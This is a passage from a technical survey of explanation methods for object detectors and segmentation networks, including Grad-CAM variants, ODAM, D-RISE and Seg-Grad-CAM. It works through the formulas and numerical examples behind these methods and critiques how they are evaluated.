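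The new factor $M_{ij}$ is 1 in the area from which the detector computes this detection's score and 0 elsewhere. The space map is the same as in SSGrad-CAM. For the teddy bear, the new map also highlighted the eyes and ears. In Yamauchi's test on Faster R-CNN, the brightest point of the map lay inside the object's box for 98% of detections, compared with about 91% for SSGrad-CAM and 92% for ODAM.

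### G-CAME

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, kept Grad-CAM's averaged weights $\alpha_k$ and put a Gaussian window over every feature map:

$$W(i,j) = \exp\Big(-\frac{(i-i_t)^2+(j-j_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The window is 1 at its centre $(i_t, j_t)$ and falls towards 0 with distance. In many one-stage detectors, a 1 × 1 convolution computes each proposal from a single position of the last feature map, so the gradient is non-zero only at that position, which is used as the centre. Multiplying activations by this gradient, as DetGrad-CAM does, would highlight a single cell. The window spreads the map over the surrounding area.

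G-CAME adds up the windowed maps in two groups, $K^+$ for feature maps with positive weights and $K^-$ for those with negative weights:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in K^+}W\circ\alpha_kA^k-\sum_{k\in K^-}W\circ\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

If the weights in $K^-$ are still negative, the minus sign makes their contributions positive. Two feature maps, each with an activation of 1, and weights of 0.4 and −0.3 would give 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, so evidence against the detection would brighten the map. Nguyen and colleagues describe the negative weights as reducing the score, so they probably mean absolute values in the second sum, which would give 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, the same as in Grad-CAM.

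The width of the window comes from the average gradient and the resolution of the feature map:

$$\sigma = \log\Big|\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big|\cdot\log\sqrt{\frac{HW}{hw}}\cdot\frac{3}{\lfloor(\sqrt{hw}-1)/2\rfloor}$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, and $h$ and $w$ are those of the feature map. The formula does not use the size of the predicted box. Suppose the gradient is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, and the detector processes the 416 × 416 photograph on grids like those of YOLOv3. On the 52 × 52 grid, $\sigma$ has a magnitude of about 2 cells, or 16 pixels. (It is negative, but the window uses its square.) On the 26 × 26 grid, the magnitude is about 4.5 cells, or 72 pixels.

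The left pedestrian's feet are 50 pixels below the centre of the box. If the detection comes from the finer grid, the window reduces any activation at the feet to less than 1% of its value. On the coarser grid, activation at the feet keeps 79% of its value, and activation on another person 60 pixels to the side would keep 71%. The map could therefore omit the feet on the finer grid and include a neighbour on the coarser one, regardless of which parts of the image the detector used.

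### The choice of layer

All these methods need a feature map that still has a spatial layout. The usual choice for convolutional detectors is the feature pyramid, a part of the network that combines the backbone's feature maps at several resolutions. The layer also limits how far the class score's gradient can reach:

| Detector | Layer and method | Where the gradient can be non-zero |
|---|---|---|
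| FCOS and RetinaNet, one-stage | Feature pyramid, for ODAM | A neighbourhood of the proposal's position |
| YOLOX, one-stage | Last convolutional layer of the class branch, for G-CAME | One position |
| Faster R-CNN, two-stage | Feature pyramid, for ODAM and G-CAME | The area of the proposal |
| DETR, transformer | Last stage of the backbone, for ODAM | Anywhere in the image |

For example, five 3 × 3 convolutions between the chosen layer and the score limit the gradient to five cells in each direction, apart from weak links that some normalisation layers add. With cells 8 pixels wide, this is an area of 88 × 88 pixels. Faster R-CNN's second stage reads only the features inside the proposal. Several positions there usually have a gradient, so *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) centres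 the window on the position with the highest gradient.

According to *ODSmoothGrad* (2023), SSGrad-CAM was first applied to SSD, a one-stage detector, and used only the class score of a detection. Yamauchi later applied SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++ to Faster R-CNN, where the mask $M$ marks the area of the proposal.

DETR has no such restriction, because its encoder lets every position exchange information with every other before the network predicts any boxes. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024), the brightest point fell inside the object's box in only 60% of ODAM maps and 62% of SSGrad-CAM maps for DETR. Both methods had exceeded 90% in Yamauchi's earlier test on Faster R-CNN. The two tests selected their detections differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the apparent precision on Faster R-CNN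 came from the detector's structure and the chosen layer.

Noise in ODAM's gradients at least partly explains its wider maps for DETR. On the same detections, D-RISE's maps had their brightest point inside the box in 89% of cases, and they also did better in a test that restores pixels in order of their saliency. A real use of context by DETR could also contribute to the width of ODAM's maps.

### How well the maps separate objects

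Zhao and Chan measured separation with an object discrimination index. They added up a map's values, its "heat", inside all the objects in the image and calculated what percentage fell on objects other than the target. They tested the maps on FCOS, with either boxes or exact outlines marking the objects:

| Method | COCO, boxes | COCO, outlines | CrowdHuman, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 72.7% | 91.4% |
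| D-RISE | 71.0% | 66.3% | 95.3% |
| ODAM | 34.8% | 19.5% | 56.9% |

ODAM's advantage is clear, and its remaining errors are partly due to how they are measured. When boxes overlap, heat on the target's own body can lie inside another object's box and count as misplaced. ODAM's misplaced heat fell from 34.8% to 19.5% when exact outlines replaced boxes, which suggests that this happened often. D-RISE's constant background adds to its misplaced heat.

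The index excludes heat on the background. A map with 90% of its heat on the road, 8% on the left pedestrian and 2% on the right one would score 20%, almost the same as ODAM's score on COCO outlines. The index therefore does not measure whether a map is compact or includes relevant context.

ODAM also did best in Zhao and Chan's CrowdHuman study, in which people had to find the detected person from the map alone. Ten participants each looked at 15 images for every method and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate judge, who did not know which method had produced each map, checked the boxes the participants drew. Participants were right for 94% of the ODAM maps, 61% of the D-RISE maps and 14% of the Grad-CAM maps. Their average confidence was 4.6 for ODAM, 2.4 for D-RISE and 1.7 for Grad-CAM.

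This is strong evidence that a reader can tell which person an ODAM map belongs to, but it is not evidence about why the detector found that person. Colouring in the predicted box would identify the person just as well without explaining the detection.

In another study, 40 people ranked maps of 120 correctly detected COCO objects by how reasonably they explained the detection. ODAM came first in 54% of the 1,200 rankings and D-RISE in 35%. The participants did not know what the detector had used, so they could judge only whether a map looked reasonable.

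### Context outside the box

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad say SSGrad-CAM can highlight only the detected object, even when the detector has used the surrounding area. They present this as an advantage over Grad-CAM. It helps readers tell which object a map belongs to, but misleads them about what the detector relied on.

Detectors can depend on areas far from the object. Saha and colleagues placed a 100 × 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of 416 × 416 images and tuned its pixels to suppress detections of one class. The patch never overlapped an object of that class, yet YOLOv2's mean average precision fell from 76% to 55%. White patches and random noise in the same place had almost no effect. The experiment shows that the corner can influence a distant detection, but it doesn't show that YOLOv2 normally relies on the corner, because the patch was designed as an attack.

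In a late feature map, a cell on the pedestrian also contains information from distant pixels, because earlier convolutions have combined them. If the road helps the detector recognise the pedestrian, a late-layer map may show the road's contribution as heat on the pedestrian. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph does not move that heat back to the road. The map correctly shows which cells the last layers used, but a cell's position is only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

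To test maps on a cue outside the box, Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the upper right corner of an object's box, so that it learned to rely on both the object and the marker. For one aeroplane, SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted almost the whole box, while Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE highlighted only the marker. None of these maps showed both causes clearly. SSGrad-CAM++ stayed on the aeroplane best, but the other two would have been more useful to a developer checking whether the detector relied on the marker.

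Yamauchi and colleagues' own method, VX-CODE, did identify both. But when a box covers no more than a fifth of the image, the method considers only patches whose centres lie inside the box or within one seventh of the image's width or height from it. In the street photograph this margin is about 59 pixels, so the map could not show a traffic light 100 pixels from a pedestrian's box.

ODAM's maps can highlight areas outside the detected object when the layer allows it. Zhao and Chan show a photograph of a man repairing a wheel next to two parked motorcycles. The detector reported a third motorcycle where the man was, and the ODAM map for this false detection highlighted parts of the two real motorcycles. A map confined to the predicted box would have shown only the man and hidden the likely cause of the error. A measure that penalises heat on other objects would have given this useful map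 a poor score.

G-CAME's results also give no support to the idea that more heat inside the object's box means a more faithful map. On COCO, 67% of G-CAME's heat lay inside the box, compared with 18% of D-RISE's. Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring 20% of pixels with the image's average colour and measured how far the detection score fell. The score fell by 42% with D-RISE's map and by 37% with G-CAME's, so G-CAME was slightly worse at finding the pixels that mattered. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such tests put maps with connected regions at a disadvantage, because pixels on an object's edges carry more information than those in its interior. That could account for a difference of this size.

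### Training a detector for separate maps

Zhao and Chan went further and changed the detector. Their training method, Odam-Train, computes ODAM maps during training and adds two penalties to the usual loss. For each object, $H_{\text{best}}$ is the map of the proposal that fits it best, $H_n$ is the map of another proposal for the same object, and $H_m$ is the map of a proposal for a different object:

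$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum -\log\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_n), \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \sum -\log\big(1-\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_m)\big)$$

The consistency penalty $L_{\text{con}}$ grows when maps of the same object differ, and the separation penalty $L_{\text{sep}}$ grows when maps of different objects are alike. If the maps of two different people have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they add 2.3 to the separation penalty, while a similarity of 0.1 adds only about 0.1.

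On CrowdHuman, the share of misplaced heat fell from 56.9% to 51.3%, while the detector's average precision barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.5%. On COCO, where fewer objects overlap, the share fell only from 34.8% to 34.1%.

Zhao and Chan also use the maps in a modified form of non-maximum suppression, Odam-NMS. Ordinary NMS can delete a correct box when two people stand close together. Odam-NMS keeps both boxes if their maps have a correlation of 0.2 or less. It also deletes a box that has a low IoU with a box already kept if the correlation between their maps is above 0.8. With the special training, FCOS's average precision on CrowdHuman rose to 89.3%. Without it, stricter thresholds still raised average precision to 88.6%, so the maps of an ordinary detector already contain usable information about which person each proposal belongs to.

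The separation penalty also discourages the detector from using the same context for different objects, at least in the layer where ODAM takes the gradient. Suppose both pedestrians in the street photograph stand beside a crossing that helps the detector to find them. Their maps might have values of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) over the left pedestrian, the right pedestrian and the crossing. Neither map has any heat on the wrong person, so the object discrimination index is 0%, the best possible score. But the cosine between the maps is 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the penalty. Removing the crossing from both maps would reduce that contribution to 0.

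The maps scored slightly worse on Zhao and Chan's faithfulness tests after Odam-Train. The area under the insertion curve (higher is better) fell from 50.3 to 46.7, and the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) rose from 72.7 to 74.5. Zhao and Chan acknowledge an apparent trade-off between faithfulness and object discrimination, "since high object discrimination implies not using context information".

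The comparison is between two different detectors, so part of the change could come from how the retrained network reacts to missing pixels. The explanation is also too strong for maps from late layers, because a retrained detector could separate its maps in the feature pyramid and still collect context earlier, in the backbone. A developer would have to cover the crossing in the photograph and run the detector again to find out whether it still uses the crossing.

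## Explaining the coordinates of a bounding box

Most gradient maps for detectors explain a class score, so they cannot show why the detector put the left edge of the left pedestrian's box at pixel 100 instead of pixel 110. For some uses, the position of an edge matters as much as the class. *LocNet* (Gidaris and Komodakis, 2015) gives the example of a robotic arm that needs a tight box to grasp an object.

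A box coordinate changes smoothly with the image, so any gradient method can use it as the target scalar. The gradient shows which pixels would move an edge of the box if they changed, and in which direction. However, many detectors do not output the position of an edge directly, and the saliency map depends on how they encode it.

### How the encoding changes the map

Many detectors predict a box as a correction to an anchor. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-driven Bounding Box Localization for Small Object Detection*, give the usual form. Here $x$ and $w$ are the centre and width of the predicted box, and $x_a$ and $w_a$ are those of the anchor:

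$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \ln\frac{w}{w_a}$$

The network outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$, and two similar numbers for the vertical direction. The right edge lies half a width to the right of the centre, so

$$x_2 = x_a + w_a t_x + \frac{w_a}{2}e^{t_w}$$

Suppose the detector finds a bicycle in the street photograph and draws a box 80 pixels wide, starting from an anchor 50 pixels wide. By the chain rule, the gradient of the right edge is

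$$\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial I} = 50\,\frac{\partial t_x}{\partial I} + 40\,\frac{\partial t_w}{\partial I}$$

The factor of 40 is half the predicted width. For the left edge, the second term has a minus sign. The table shows what this does to the effects of small changes in two parts of the bicycle:

| Region | Effect on $t_x$ | Effect on $t_w$ | Effect on left edge | Effect on right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
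| Rear wheel | 0.04 | −0.05 | 4.0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| Front wheel | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.2 pixels | 2.2 pixels |

The rear wheel is the stronger influence in the maps for both raw outputs, but it disappears from the map for the right edge. Both results are correct, because the change in the rear wheel shifts the box to the right and also narrows it. These effects cancel at the right edge and add up at the left edge. A user who wants to explain the position of an edge should therefore convert the outputs to image coordinates before computing the gradient.

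Converting to pixels also makes objects of different sizes comparable. A change of 0.1 in $t_x$ moves the centre by 5 pixels if the anchor is 50 pixels wide, and by 20 pixels if it is 200 pixels wide. Sun and colleagues studied the corresponding effect in training, where the same error in pixels produces a larger gradient when the anchor is small.

FCOS predicts the distances from a point inside the box to its four edges, so each edge depends on a single output. Converting an edge to image coordinates then multiplies its whole gradient map by one factor, which is negative for the left and top edges, and leaves the pattern unchanged. The same is true of any coordinate that depends on only one output, even if the detector predicts the logarithm of a distance.

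Some detectors predict a set of probabilities for a coordinate instead of a single number. Gidaris and Komodakis divided the area around a candidate box into rows and columns, and trained a network to give each one a probability of being a border of the object. To find out why the network placed a border at column 100 rather than column 110, a user can explain the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The probabilities can also show uncertainty in the prediction. For two cows standing together, the probability curves for the left and right borders each had two peaks.

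Sun and colleagues kept a single coordinate but computed it as an average $\hat t$ of fixed grid values $y_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$. The derivative of $\hat t$ with respect to the logit of grid value $i$ is $p_i(y_i - \hat t)$. With two grid values, 0 and 1, the average is the probability of the second value. A map for such a coordinate can therefore fade as the probability concentrates on one grid value, just as the map for a class probability does near 1.

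### What the anchor has already settled

Suppose the bicycle's anchor is 50 pixels wide and centred at pixel 200, so its edges are at 175 and 225. The predicted box is centred at 205 and has its right edge at 245, only 20 pixels from the anchor's right edge. The anchor's position is a constant in the formula, so it gets no attribution.

The photograph influenced which anchor supplied the box, because non-maximum suppression kept this proposal and deleted others, but that choice has no useful gradient. A coordinate map therefore explains the correction to the anchor's starting position, not why the box is in this part of the photograph.

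In Faster R-CNN, the second stage corrects a proposal that the first stage has already fitted to the image. If the software treats the proposal as a constant when it computes gradients, the map omits everything that helped to place the proposal.

For integrated gradients, the anchor also affects the reference value. With a black baseline, the attributions sum to the edge's predicted position in the photograph minus the position the network predicts from the same anchor on the black image. If the network predicts no correction on the black image, the reference for the bicycle's right edge is 225, and the attributions sum to 20 pixels. An anchor 100 pixels wide with the same centre could have produced the same box, but its right edge is at 250, so the attributions would sum to −5 pixels. The attributions would therefore explain the same edge as a shift to the right from one anchor and a shift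 to the left from the other.

The corrections may not be zero on a black image, so the user has to run the detector on that image to find the actual reference. To compare 245 with another position, the user has to set that reference separately, as with a predicted distance or age.

### Four maps for each box

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source toolkit that makes five maps for each detection, one for the class logit and one for each edge of the box. It converts the box offsets to image coordinates before computing the gradient, so the four box maps explain edges rather than offsets such as $t_x$. Expressing the coordinates as fractions of the image's size only divides all the values in a map by the same number.

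The toolkit offers integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Either can be combined with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Guided backpropagation is an awkward choice for coordinates because its maps for the two directions in which an edge can move differ in more than sign. With ordinary gradients, the map for $-x_2$ is the negative of the map for $x_2$, so one calculation covers both directions. With guided backpropagation, the calculation for $x_2$ keeps only the neurons in the last hidden layer that push the edge to the right, and the calculation for $-x_2$ keeps only those that push it to the left.

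Padmanabhan and colleagues tried the toolkit on three detectors. For a picture of a cat, the maps from EfficientDet-D0 visibly corresponded to the box edges they explained, while those from Faster R-CNN had a sharp checkerboard pattern. Such a regular pattern more likely comes from the network's layers than from the cat.

They also compared versions of another detector, SSD, that differed in their backbones, the parts that extract features from the image. On pictures of marine debris, the saliency maps for the version with a VGG16 backbone highlighted the upper half of a chain's box for the top edge and the lower half for the bottom edge. The maps for other versions did not show this pattern. They checked ten randomly chosen images and found the same behaviour.

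*ODSmoothGrad* (2023) also describes separate maps for the four coordinates. It first starts the backward pass from individual anchors of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, then switches to the finished detections and averages over 20 noisy copies of the image. The maps became clearer, but both changes were made together, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

Noise can move a detection, so the program has to match boxes between copies, and it requires an IoU of at least 0.7. The left pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, so a copy fails this condition if the noise moves one vertical edge inwards by more than 12 pixels. The average therefore probably leaves out the copies in which the edge moved most.

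The paper also describes SmoothGrad as averaging the absolute values of the gradients. This loses the direction in which a pixel moves the edge and keeps much of the noise. If the gradient at an irrelevant pixel is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 signed values is typically about 0.2 in size, while the average of 20 absolute values is about 0.8.

To test the maps, the researchers took confident detections from COCO and cut each object's true outline into thirds. They reduced each map to its bright area and measured how much of it fell on the matching third, such as the left third for the left edge, and how much fell on the middle third for comparison. They reported a significant overlap with the matching thirds.

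A map that highlights both ends of an object equally would pass this comparison as a map of the left edge, because half its bright area is on the left third and none is in the middle. Yet it does not distinguish the left edge from the right. Zhao and Chan found a similar pattern in the attention weights of DETR's decoder, which highlighted all the extremities of a zebra at once, while ODAM's map for the right edge highlighted the zebra's right side.

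The test also penalises a map that correctly highlights something outside the object. The *ODSmoothGrad* researchers attributed some of their low scores to features that did not belong to the detected class. These maps may be the most useful ones for a developer. In Zhao and Chan's examples of surfboards whose boxes had a misplaced right edge, the maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg and the sea horizon. Covering the leg and running the detector again would show whether the leg caused the error.

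### Reducing the box to one number

Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, turned the whole box into one number before applying Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. They used either the length of the box's diagonal or its slope, which for a box of width $w$ and height $h$ are

$$D = \sqrt{w^2 + h^2}, \qquad m = \frac{h}{w}$$

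They believed they were the first to explain the regression of box coordinates, but DExT, ODAM and *ODSmoothGrad* had already done so.

The left pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, so its diagonal is about 108 pixels. One more pixel of height adds 0.93 pixels to the diagonal, while one more pixel of width adds only 0.37. A map for the diagonal therefore mostly explains the height. Neither the diagonal nor the slope changes when the box moves without changing size, so a feature that pulls the entire box 10 pixels to the right would get no attribution from either.

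Grad-CAM would still have this problem if the target were the box's position, because it averages gradients over the image. Suppose a feature map responds to outlines and has an activation of 1 on both sides of the pedestrian. For the width of the box, the gradient might be 1 on each side, which averages to 1. For the horizontal position of the box's centre, the gradient might be −1 on the left and 1 on the right. These average to 0, so the outlines disappear from the saliency map even though they help to place the box. ODAM multiplies activations and gradients at each location, which would give −1 and 1 before its blur and ReLU.

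Nogueira and colleagues found that maps for the diagonal and the slope were often vague. They introduced contrastive boxes, which are shifted or rescaled copies of the predicted box. Such a box makes the reference explicit, since the user can ask "why here and not 10 pixels to the left?" One possible target for this question is the squared distance between the coordinates $b_i$ of the predicted box and the coordinates $c_i$ of the contrastive one:

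$$T = \sum_i (b_i - c_i)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial I} = 2\sum_i (b_i - c_i)\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial I}$$

If the contrastive box lies 10 pixels to the left, only the two vertical edges differ, each by 10 pixels. The gradient is then 20 times the sum of the maps for those two edges, and it explains the horizontal position of the box. If the contrastive box has the same centre but is wider, the two differences have opposite signs and the map explains the width.

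Nogueira and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and D-RISE gave the most localised maps overall, and they considered the regions from D-RISE more meaningful. They judged this mainly by looking at the maps, but also used numerical measures.

### Extremes, centres and the sign of the gradient

After examining many ODAM maps, Zhao and Chan concluded that detectors use the central area of an object to predict its class and its extremes to predict its box. They did not measure this difference.

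A few pictures from a masking method support them. Yamauchi and colleagues added a setting $\alpha$ to a match score made of the IoU and the cosine similarity of the class probabilities:

$$s_\alpha = \mathrm{IoU}^{\,1-\alpha}\cdot \cos^{\,\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, which puts nearly all the weight on the box, the map for a surfboard highlighted its front and rear. With $\alpha = 0.99$, which puts nearly all the weight on the class, it highlighted the rear and the sea outside the box. For an apple, the box setting emphasised areas near the outline of the box, and the class setting also highlighted other apples. Position hardly counts in the class setting, so a proposal for another apple can be the best match, and the map no longer explains just the one apple.

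The tendency to highlight extremes also depends on the sign of the gradient. On FCOS, ODAM's final ReLU keeps only what expands the box. When Zhao and Chan reversed the gradient to show what shrinks the box, the highlighted areas tended to lie further inside the object. Their examples suggest that evidence for a larger box lies at the object's extremes, while evidence for a smaller one lies nearer the middle.

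They asked ten people to rank four versions of the map by how well each explained an edge. Each person answered 20 questions, which gave 200 rankings:

| What the map shows | Ranked best | Ranked worst | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what expands the box | 37.5% | 13.0% | 2.06 |
| Both directions, in different colours | 32.0% | 21.5% | 2.39 |
| Absolute values | 19.0% | 24.5% | 2.55 |
| Only what shrinks the box | 11.5% | 41.0% | 3.01 |

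The difference in average rank between the top two versions was statistically significant, but the participants did not know what the detector had used. Most people would expect the left edge of a box to depend on the left end of the object, and the expanding map is the most likely to meet that expectation. It can still be the wrong map for the task. If a box cuts off a pedestrian's feet, the developer needs to know what kept the bottom edge from going lower, and the expanding map does not show that.

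For a detector whose boxes are in image coordinates, the same ReLU keeps whatever increases the coordinate being explained. This expands the box at its right and bottom edges but shrinks it at its left and top edges. To get four comparable maps, all showing what expands the box, the user has to explain $-x_1$, $-y_1$, $x_2$ and $y_2$.

### Merging the maps

Four maps per object are a lot to examine, so researchers often merge them. Zhao and Chan took the maximum of the class map and the four coordinate maps. In these merged maps, DETR appeared to focus more on the extremities of objects than convolutional detectors did.

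The maximum depends on the units, because Zhao and Chan's formula doesn't put the maps on a common scale. Suppose a region has an attribution of 0.3 for the class score and 5 pixels for the left edge. The maximum is 5, regardless of the class score. If the software expresses the edge as a fraction of the photograph's 416-pixel width, the 5 becomes 0.012 and the maximum is now the class score's 0.3.

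Yamauchi and colleagues merged only the four coordinate maps. They divided each by its largest value and added the results:

$$H = \frac{H_{\text{left}}}{\max H_{\text{left}}} + \frac{H_{\text{top}}}{\max H_{\text{top}}} + \frac{H_{\text{right}}}{\max H_{\text{right}}} + \frac{H_{\text{bottom}}}{\max H_{\text{bottom}}}$$

This removes the problem of units but, like any such rescaling, hides how large each effect was.

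Adding the four coordinate maps also ranks regions differently from taking their maximum. Suppose each map is rescaled to a maximum of 1. A pedestrian's torso scores 0.5 in all four maps, while a foot scores 1 for the bottom edge and 0 for the others. The sum gives the torso 2 and the foot 1, while the maximum gives the torso 0.5 and the foot 1. A user could conclude that either the torso or the foot determined the box, depending on how the maps were combined.

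If the method keeps the signs and units, arithmetic on the edge maps avoids these problems. Subtracting the left edge's map from the right edge's map gives a map for the width, and averaging the two gives a map for the horizontal position. The bicycle's rear wheel, for example, has an effect of 4 pixels on the left edge and 0 on the right, so its effect is −4 pixels on the width and 2 pixels on the position.

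### Overlap as the target

Masking methods don't need to merge maps, because they can explain the overlap between the original box $L^*$ and the best box on the masked image:

$$T(x) = \max_j \mathrm{IoU}\big(L^*, L_j(x)\big)$$

The IoU is the match score of D-RISE without the class and objectness factors. It combines the four edges, weighting each according to the shape of the box. Moving the left edge of the left pedestrian's box outwards by 10 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.80, while moving the top edge outwards by the same amount lowers it only to 0.91.

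The target does not suit gradient methods because it has no derivative at the box's original position. If the left edge moves inwards by a small distance $\delta$, the IoU is $(40-\delta)/40$. If the edge moves outwards, the IoU is $40/(40+\delta)$. Both are close to $1 - \delta/40$, so the IoU falls at the same rate on either side and has a kink at the original position. A program may return zero there, or the slope on one side, depending on how it handles ties, but none of these values explains the position of the edge. Masks large enough to move the box avoid this problem.

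Yamauchi and colleagues used this target to compare methods on 1,000 DETR detections from COCO. They restored or removed parts of the image in the order given by each map and recorded the IoU. For the gradient methods, they used the normalised sum of the four coordinate maps.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.799 | 0.474 | 0.325 |
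| Grad-CAM++ | 0.729 | 0.521 | 0.208 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.864 | 0.401 | 0.463 |
| D-RISE | 0.881 | 0.397 | 0.484 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.484 |
| ODAM | 0.885 | 0.383 | 0.502 |
| VX-CODE | 0.926 | 0.238 | 0.688 |

VX-CODE leads partly because the test measures what the method optimizes. It adds or removes patches one step at a time according to their effect on the IoU, and the test then adds or removes patches in that order and measures the same IoU. The result shows that the search works, but is weaker evidence of how VX-CODE would do under a different test.

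The close result between D-RISE and ODAM is more informative. ODAM came out slightly ahead, even though D-RISE explained the quantity that the test measured and ODAM explained four coordinates that the researchers then had to merge. When Yamauchi and colleagues tested whole DETR detections, with class included, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.690 for D-RISE and 0.509 for ODAM. ODAM's disadvantage on whole detections therefore did not carry over to the box coordinates.

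Deletion scores were also much worse for boxes alone. D-RISE scored 0.397, compared with 0.149 for whole detections. This is probably because a box of any class and any confidence counts towards the IoU target, which can therefore stay high after the object has disappeared. In an anchor-based detector, an anchor 50 pixels wide and 100 high could enclose the left pedestrian's box. If the network predicted no correction to this anchor on a fully masked photograph, the IoU with the original box would still be 0.8, and only the remaining 0.2 would depend on what the photograph shows.

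## Explaining a segmentation mask

The outline of a segmentation mask has no coordinates for a user to pick as a target. It results from thousands of pixel labels, each with its own logits. In 2020, Vinogradova and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to this kind of output by adding logits together. Their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, takes a set $\mathcal M$ of output pixels and uses the sum of their logits for class $c$ where Grad-CAM uses the class score:

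$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M} y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c_{ij}$ is the logit at output pixel $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the feature map $A^k$. The rest is ordinary Grad-CAM. The user has to choose the set of output pixels and the layer, and both choices can change the map completely.

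### Which output pixels to include

For the class "person" in the street photograph, the usual sets ask these questions:

| Output pixel set | Question |
|---|---|
| One pixel on the left pedestrian's coat | What raises the person logit at this point? |
| The left pedestrian's 2,000 pixels | What raises it across this one person? |
| The predicted mask | What raises it wherever the network chose "person"? |
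| All 173,056 pixels | What raises it on average, including on the road and in the sky? |

Vinogradova and colleagues showed a map for a single road pixel and another for a whole image. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (Asare, Nguyen and Bagci, 2025) used the predicted mask from a network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, in colonoscopy images. Talies and colleagues averaged over the whole output of their crack-tip network because this "retains the maximal amount of information".

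A whole-image target gives most of its weight to pixels outside the object. Suppose a patch of sky raises the person logit by 0.05 at 150,000 background pixels, which adds 7,500 to the sum without changing any label. If the left pedestrian's head raises the logit by 3 at all 2,000 pixels of the body, it adds only 6,000, so the sky counts for more than the head. The imbalance is greater for crack tips, since Talies and colleagues trained their network to mark a patch of 25 pixels in an output of 65,536.

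The predicted mask avoids this problem but leaves out whatever the network missed. If the network labels the pedestrian's feet "road", the feet are not in the mask, and the map cannot explain the mistake. To explain it, a user has to select the feet's pixels by hand. A saliency map for the person logits minus the road logits, summed over those pixels, would then show what favoured the wrong label.

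A sum over many pixels can also hide a region whose effects on different pixels cancel out. Summing over smaller sets of pixels reduces this risk but produces more maps to look at.

### Late layers repeat the mask

Most of these studies use a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the photograph in steps to a small stack of feature maps, the bottleneck, and its decoder enlarges them back to full size. At each size, a skip connection copies the encoder's feature maps straight to the decoder.

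Vinogradova and colleagues computed maps at several points between the bottleneck and the output. The later the layer, the more the map looked like the logits and the predicted mask. A short calculation shows why. In many U-Nets, the last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes each logit from the feature values at the same pixel:

$$y_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij} + b$$

The gradient of the summed logits is $w_k$ at every pixel in $\mathcal M$ and 0 elsewhere. Its average is $w_k$ times the fraction of pixels in $\mathcal M$, so the Seg-Grad-CAM map is

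$$L_{ij} = \frac{|\mathcal M|}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_{ij} - b)$$

This is the logit map, shifted by the bias and with its negative values removed. The choice of output pixels changes only the map's overall brightness, and rescaling removes that difference. A user who selects the left pedestrian, the right pedestrian or a single pixel of sky therefore gets the same map for "person".

Asare and colleagues took gradients at the final decoder feature maps, which they describe as feeding a 1 × 1 convolution. Their network labels a pixel "polyp" when its logit is above about zero. Unless the bias is large, the map therefore has to highlight the predicted polyp and little else. They concluded that the network "focuses strictly on the polyp region" and not on the surrounding folds, but a network that used the neighbouring folds to find polyps would produce the same kind of map if its masks were accurate.

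*Pixel-Precise Explainable Stress Indexing* (2026), a study of crop disease, still extracts activation maps from the final decoder layer of a U-Net and presents them as explanations of the network's segmentations. It treats low background activation over leaves as validation of part of its disease index. Talies and colleagues had also tried the final decoder layers, but they found the maps uninformative and moved to the encoder and the bottleneck.

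### The bottleneck omits the skip connections

The bottleneck is the most common choice, but its maps are coarse. If the encoder halves the street photograph's width and height four times, the bottleneck has 26 × 26 cells, each 16 pixels wide. The left pedestrian's box is about 2.5 cells wide and 6 cells high. The problem is worse for smaller inputs, which are common with three-dimensional medical scans because the scans take up a lot of memory.

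Information that travels through a skip connection bypasses the bottleneck, so a bottleneck map cannot include it. Suppose the person logit at the edge of the coat is $2B + 3S$, where $B$ comes from the bottleneck and $S$ from a skip connection, and both equal 1. The bottleneck map can account for only 2 of the 5 units. The missing part probably matters most for the outline, because skip connections supply the fine spatial detail that the encoder loses.

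Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, describe the general difficulty by comparing a classifier with a U-Net. The last convolutional layer of a classifier both summarises the image and determines the output. A U-Net splits these roles between the bottleneck, which summarises the image but does not determine the output alone, and the last decoder layer, which determines the output without summarising the image.

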